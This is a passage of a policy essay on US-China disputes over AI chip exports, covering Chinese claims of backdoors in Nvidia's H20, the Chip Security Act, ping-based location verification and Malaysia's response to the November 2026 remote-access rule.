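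Nvidia's first denial covered disabling more fully than tracking, because a chip that only reports its location does not let anyone control it. The longer statement also ruled out spyware, which would presumably include secret location reports. Nvidia had an obvious interest in denying everything, since China had provided 13 per cent of its revenue in the previous financial year, according to Tech Edition (2025). But hiding a backdoor would also have put that business at risk, because a Chinese laboratory might have found it.

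In November 2026 Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking the act called for, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If his account is accurate, the Chinese regulator was right that tracking was feasible. But that is not evidence that the H20 contained a tracker. If anything, a conversation about whether Nvidia could add tracking suggests that it had not already done so.

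### What Beijing told buyers

State media continued to press Nvidia in August 2025. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how anyone could trust Nvidia and demanded "convincing security proofs" (Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*). The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, notes that the commentary never ran in print. A young editor posted it on the newspaper's WeChat account, in a chatty style that the paper does not use to state the leadership's views. The project reads it as intimidation. On 10 August an account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", though the first two complaints had nothing to do with backdoors (Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025)).

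Chinese officials also wrote directly to companies. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that they had spent several weeks discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

Late in 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. By May 2026 the United States had approved ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing was then the main obstacle. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import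 approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason, so it is unclear whether Beijing's restrictions were the cause.

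Chinese companies still wanted American hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allowed. Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* reports that several customers had ordered another chip that Nvidia was tailoring for China. On the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than six million yuan. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The buyers were evidently less worried about backdoors than the regulator had been, or needed the computing power enough to buy the chips anyway.

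Meanwhile Chinese suppliers were trying to take over the less demanding work of inference, or running trained models. In June 2026 Huawei and a branch of China Mobile said they had tested an inference system on a live telephone network, using Huawei's Ascend chips. In September Huawei opened development of its Ascend software to outside programmers, which should make it easier for programmers to move away from Nvidia's software. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, quote the industry analyst Xiang Ligang, who said that many inference tasks do not need high-end chips. He conceded that training the largest models still requires them.

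### Beijing's motives

The evidence best supports the view that China objects because it wants to depend less on American supplies. The April 2025 ban had shown that Washington could stop deliveries without doing anything to the chips themselves. Beijing's preference for using Chinese processors for inference is a sensible precaution against another ban, because existing services could keep running on them and companies would mainly lose the ability to train new models.

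The same policy protects Chinese chipmakers by reserving for them the part of the market where they can compete. Some commentators welcomed the H20 affair for that reason, and Asia Times reports their concern that strong demand for the chip would cut into Huawei's sales. It is unclear from the purchases alone whether officials cared more about secure supplies or Huawei's sales, and they may have seen no conflict between the two.

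Chinese officials were probably sincere in fearing for data security in government work. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in confidential posts use Chinese ones. The United States had banned Huawei's routers in 2019 out of a similar fear. But Beijing later let some of China's largest internet companies have tens of thousands of H200s, which belong to the same generation of Nvidia designs as the H20. Either Nvidia had reassured the regulator in private, or officials thought the risk was tolerable for commercial work.

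The evidence that China objected as a bargaining tactic is mostly timing. The summons came two days after trade talks in Sweden. Asia Times describes the return of the H20 as an American concession in exchange for rare earth minerals, though China's commerce ministry denied having asked for it. By casting doubt on the chip, Beijing could make the concession look less valuable. In November 2026 the ministry also threatened countermeasures against a new American rule on chips, just before a meeting of the two presidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). But the two governments negotiated so often that many announcements would have fallen close to a meeting anyway. Beijing also held back H200s that Washington had already released, which it is unlikely to have done if it had complained about the H20 only to get better chips.

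Sovereignty has the least evidence as a separate motive. The regulator's notice discussed protecting users and their data, while the comparison of cybersecurity with national territory came from the WeChat commentary. In November 2026 the commerce ministry did promise to defend "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but it was objecting to limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, not to tracking. When the Chinese embassy responded to the Chip Security Act and two other bills in July 2026, it complained of damage to supply chains and the politicising of trade. Its statement, quoted in Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), does not mention backdoors.

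### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Unlike the nuclear buyers, China is the target of the American controls. Washington wanted the power stations in India and Japan to succeed, and passing inspections helped them keep getting fuel. Washington does not want China to have its best chips. If a location check found one of those chips in Shanghai, the owner could not pass by proving that the use was peaceful. Better inspection terms, like those India and Japan negotiated, would therefore do little to settle the dispute.

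Beijing also had not agreed to let the United States track Nvidia's chips in return for supplies, whereas India had accepted inspections at Tarapur on such terms. The H200 licences come closest to such a bargain because the United States attached security conditions to them, but those conditions were American export policy, not part of an agreement with China. Beijing responded by holding most of the chips at the border. In 1960 India had warned that onerous conditions would drive countries to develop their own uranium. China was already replacing American chips in some of their uses, which made refusal less harmful to it than it would have been to India at Tarapur.

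China also objected before anyone had imposed a tracking requirement. Congress was still negotiating the bill in November 2026 (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The H20 affair is therefore evidence of how Beijing reacts to the prospect of tracking, but not of whether experience with a working system would have softened the objection, as Smyth believed was happening with India in 1963.

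Chip buyers may be harder to reassure than reactor buyers were. Indian officials could accompany an American inspector around Tarapur and watch what he examined. A Chinese buyer cannot see everything inside an H20, and Nvidia would struggle to prove that nothing is hidden there.

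## American chip checks in partner countries

The United States has a different problem in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore, India and the Gulf states, which can buy its advanced chips but might let them reach China. These buyers are more like India and Japan in the 1960s, because Washington wants to sell to them and they can satisfy it by showing that the chips have stayed where they should be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

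### End-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, already sends officials abroad on end-use checks to confirm that buyers are using exports as their licences allow. In June 2025 Commerce agents checked Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and interviewed a Chinese businesswoman connected with it. Singapore law enforcement officers took part, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

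A government's agents can't lawfully investigate in another country without that country's consent. Japan gave its consent in advance in its 1958 nuclear agreement, but a chip sale needs no such treaty, so American officials depend on the host government's cooperation. The United States can still penalise a company if its host government refuses. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that if a host government held up a check for 60 days, the department would put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List, which stops suppliers from selling it American technology without a licence.

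An investigation can be slow even when the host country cooperates. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Singapore has confirmed that it also investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Nothing in these events suggests that Singapore delayed the Americans.

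The bureau also has to work out whom to visit. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and any of them could divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the bureau had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. It could visit more buyers to compensate, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained.

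Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had also secretly put location devices in chip shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert. Such a device can follow a crate across borders without any host country's permission, but it is little use once somebody finds it or unpacks the servers. It can help investigate particular suspects, but could hardly serve as a routine check on every buyer.

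### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would introduce a routine check. Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

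The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, would make the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The bill singles out no partner country, so it would apply equally to India, the Gulf states, Malaysia and close American allies.

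The mechanism need not be part of the chip, despite its name. Newsroom America lists three options: inspections of the buyer's facilities, attestations by companies, or signals that reveal roughly where a chip is. Rehman counts about four, any one of which would be enough, and notes that the Commerce Department would choose. In a July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee, U.S.-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries would make the attestations.

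These options differ widely in how intrusive they are for a host government. An audit brings outsiders into a data centre on its territory, though the definition Rehman quotes does not require them to be American officials, and a company could presumably hire its own auditors. A location signal does not require anyone to enter the building. An attestation is the least intrusive option but also the weakest evidence, because a company deceived by its customer will attest to something false in good faith. Partner governments therefore cannot tell from the bill how intrusive the checks will be.

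Rehman mainly objects that the bill calls the audits "periodic" and does not require surprise visits, so owners could remove incriminating objects before the auditors came. If chips have been smuggled out, however, the evidence is more likely to be an empty rack. An owner with enough warning might fill it with borrowed servers, but auditors could detect the substitution by comparing serial numbers with the sales records. Surprise visits would still be better, because they leave no time to borrow servers or forge serial-number labels.

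The committee also gave Commerce more time than the original bill had done, and Rehman suspects that chip companies lobbied for this.

| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year of enactment |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
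| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might begin as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as the end of 2030, though Commerce could act sooner.

The reporting rule could matter more to buyers than the deadlines. If a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted, someone would have to tell the bureau. An honest buyer could therefore come under suspicion because its chips were switched off or because it kept them on a network with no outside connection, as a bank or a defence ministry might.

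The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the checks would cost the American government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or about $2 million a year. That would not pay for many American inspectors abroad, so the office seems to assume that companies would do most of the checking.

The bill's supporters tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 they moved to include it with two other measures on chip exports. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to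 China* (2026), and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three bills. On 4 December Congress was expected to publish the defence bill within days. The Chip Security Act was thus close to passing, but negotiators could still change the committee's terms.

### How a signal limits a chip's distance

Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore pings the chip and receives a reply after six milliseconds. The one-way trip therefore took at most three milliseconds, in which a signal can travel 600 kilometres through optical fibre.

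The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply through fibre, so the chip that answered in six milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Radio signals travel faster, at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, but a cheat who used a radio link could still place the chip no more than 900 kilometres away.

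Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra also lie within 600 kilometres of the server, so the chip might have left Johor or even Malaysia. More servers in different cities would narrow the area. A rough location may be enough for the United States, which mainly wants to know whether the chip is in China.

If the answer took 26 milliseconds instead, the chip could be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, or in Johor on a congested network. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, because congestion, indirect cables and the chip's own processing can only add time. If no reply came back in under 20 milliseconds, the bureau would have good reason to send someone to look.

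The test is stricter for partners closer to China. Delhi is about 350 kilometres from Tibet, so a server there would need a reply within three and a half milliseconds to rule out Chinese territory. A chip in the same city could reply that quickly over a good network. In Singapore the test allows much more delay.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this approach as the most promising. It is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, because someone can feed a GPS receiver false signals but can't make a reply from Shenzhen reach Singapore faster than light. The weak point is the chip's secret key. If smugglers could copy the key, they could leave a small computer in Johor to answer the pings while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

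### Comparing inspections with pings

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the available methods for tracking chips. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They examined physical, mail-in and video inspections, software that inventories equipment, and several ways of locating a chip electronically, such as by GPS or by the network it connects to.

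Only physical inspections and pings met all four requirements. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. With video, for example, the person holding the camera decides what the inspector sees.

The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect, and at what cost. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a strong result in favour of pings, since it held under every set of assumptions they tried. But the comparison does not predict how much smuggling either method would stop, and Feldgoise said that exactly how much they would deter was unknowable.

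He also said that pings had serious limitations, and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. Pings can cheaply check a very large number of chips and pick out the few that need a visit, and an inspector can then find out whether a chip is missing or merely has a bad connection. Partner countries would receive fewer inspectors this way than under regular audits, but those who came would be investigating a suspected offence, which a host might find more embarrassing than a routine visit.

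The CSET researchers recommended that the bureau initially let companies use any method that met the four requirements. The Chip Security Act is looser because it allows attestations, which an inspector cannot verify without other evidence. It also lets Commerce choose the method, whereas the researchers wanted companies to have some say in that choice.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

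The association and Foster could both be right, because Nvidia may be able to build a system that nobody has yet tested on hundreds of thousands of chips in other people's data centres. In December 2025 Nvidia took a step towards such a system by announcing Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. But smugglers, unlike customers who choose to run such a tool, would have a reason to fake their chips' location.

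*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which Avellar co-wrote for IAPS, proposes checks that could be in place in about a year, which matches the deadline in the committee's text. The text requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. If pings did not work, Commerce could require audits instead. The industry's objection is therefore a better argument against requiring pings than against the bill. CSET estimates that the companies would do no better with audits for the same money.

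A more basic criticism is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The criticism is correct, and better signal timing cannot fix the problem. The article also argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, but this matters less because an occasional ping would be enough to show that a chip had not moved to China.

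The sponsors' best argument to partner countries is that checks would let them buy more. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that without checks the bureau has to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which help smugglers. The July 2025 draft likewise referred to "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners, but that phrase does not oblige Commerce to approve a sale to a buyer that passes the checks. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Buyers might trust it less if they had to accept the checks and still could not count on receiving chips.

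### The rule of November 2026

Without waiting for Congress, the administration put a new rule into effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule. It deals with Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries, a problem that location checks cannot solve, and also makes the chips harder to ship to five places.

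Under the first part, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so about 760 would reach the threshold. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

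A data centre must now find out who its customers are and who owns them. An American inspector could not discover a customer's owners by looking at the servers, and the bureau has in effect given the job of investigating ownership to the companies that sell the computing power.

The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including the Gulf states. India is on neither list, but an Indian data centre that rented enough chips to Chinese companies would fall under the first part.

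Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need the licence for the five countries, provided that monthly reports are filed. If a Malaysian company and an American one build data centres side by side in Johor, only the Malaysian company needs Washington's permission for its chips. The bureau may have better information about American owners and can punish them more easily at home. But the exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage over local firms, so the five governments could call the rule discriminatory both for singling out their countries and for favouring American companies inside them.

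Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule without first publishing a draft for comment. The public had 60 days to comment afterwards. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule threatens penalties for governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences or lower its standing in the export control system.

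### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the new restrictions.

He did so before he knew exactly what they required. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that on the same day he was asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once the Americans had officially communicated their terms.

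Malaysia also began to do some of the checking itself. A deputy minister told parliament on 19 November that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). But Malaysian officials had no proper records of who was buying the chips, and by 1 December Johari had asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). He complained that Washington expected Malaysia to enforce a rule without giving it the necessary information. This is almost the opposite of objecting to foreign inspectors, since he wanted the Americans to involve his government more.

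The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was more guarded. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he expressed concern about the restrictions but said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not agree to anything that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had already told President Trump this.

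Anwar's description of the American conditions does not match the November rule. He said that chips American companies made in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States, whereas the rule mainly covers chips entering Malaysia and who may use them there. He may have been describing a separate part of the trade negotiations. His words are good evidence that he would tolerate special conditions on American business, but weaker evidence that he had accepted every part of the rule.

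Washington may also find Anwar's limit easy to accept, because a Chinese company doesn't need an American licence to build a data centre in Malaysia with Chinese chips. He was defending Malaysia's sovereign right to do business with China, but he did not complain about American officials entering Malaysian data centres. He also does not seem to have objected that American-owned data centres were exempt from the licence.

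Malaysia complied under the threat of trade penalties, and ministers who feared losing chips had reason to keep their complaints mild. They were also reacting to paperwork in the first two weeks of a new rule. If Commerce later chose on-site audits under the Chip Security Act, ministers might object more. Malaysia is only one of the five countries, and the others have different interests. Singapore had been working with American agents since at least June 2025, while Brazil is far from the Southeast Asian smuggling routes that prompted much of the concern.

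### Who would hold the keys and the records

Under the Chip Security Act, the US Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and receive the reports. An optional provision would also let it keep a record of where every exported advanced chip was and who was using it. Rehman wants Congress to make the record compulsory because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. IAPS also recommends combining pings with a central registry of chips. If the registry were American, a partner government would still depend on the United States for facts about its own territory, which was Johari's difficulty in December.

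The technology would allow other governments or an international agency to take part. Anyone can check a chip's signature with a public key, which matches the chip's secret key but can't be used to forge a reply. Malaysia could therefore run its own timing servers and test the same chips as the Americans without either side learning the chips' secret keys. Each side would also know where its own servers were, which matters because the calculation fails if a server that is supposed to be in Singapore is somewhere else.

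Everyone would still have to trust the chip's maker. If Nvidia kept copies of the secret keys, or an American agency obtained them, either could produce a false reply. An international agency might audit how factories install the keys, but it would need access to commercially sensitive designs. China would have particular reason to insist on such an audit because it fears hidden functions in Nvidia's chips.

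Competitors could use a complete list of chips and users to learn how much computing power a company had, and rival governments could use it to find the chips. A jointly run registry could keep most of this information confidential and report only the chips that failed a check. But the host country would probably want more detail about chips on its own territory. Malaysian customs officers, for example, cannot trace a shipment if they know only that chips are missing.

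Foster has proposed going further than location checks. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced chips, and that a system would verify a chip's licence before the chip could connect. If the United States alone issued the licences, it could stop a partner's data centre from running by withholding them.

Sharing control over such licences would not automatically protect the buyer. If a chip needed approval from both the United States and Malaysia, either government could shut it down. If approval from either was enough, the United States could not shut it down alone, but Malaysia could keep it running after it had been diverted. The two governments could give an agency the deciding vote, but each would then have to trust it not to favour the other.

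None of the current American measures would check data centres in the United States. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the country or move within a foreign one, and the November rule covers data centres abroad. That scope makes sense for catching smugglers, who have to get the chips out of the United States first. It would suit a treaty limiting how much computing power anyone could use to train AI models much less well, because the record Rehman wants would omit the chips in American data centres. Reciprocal checks are technically possible, since a server in Virginia could time replies from chips there just as easily as one in Singapore can for Johor. But Congress would have to let foreign or international officials see the results, as President Johnson offered to do with civilian reactors in 1967.
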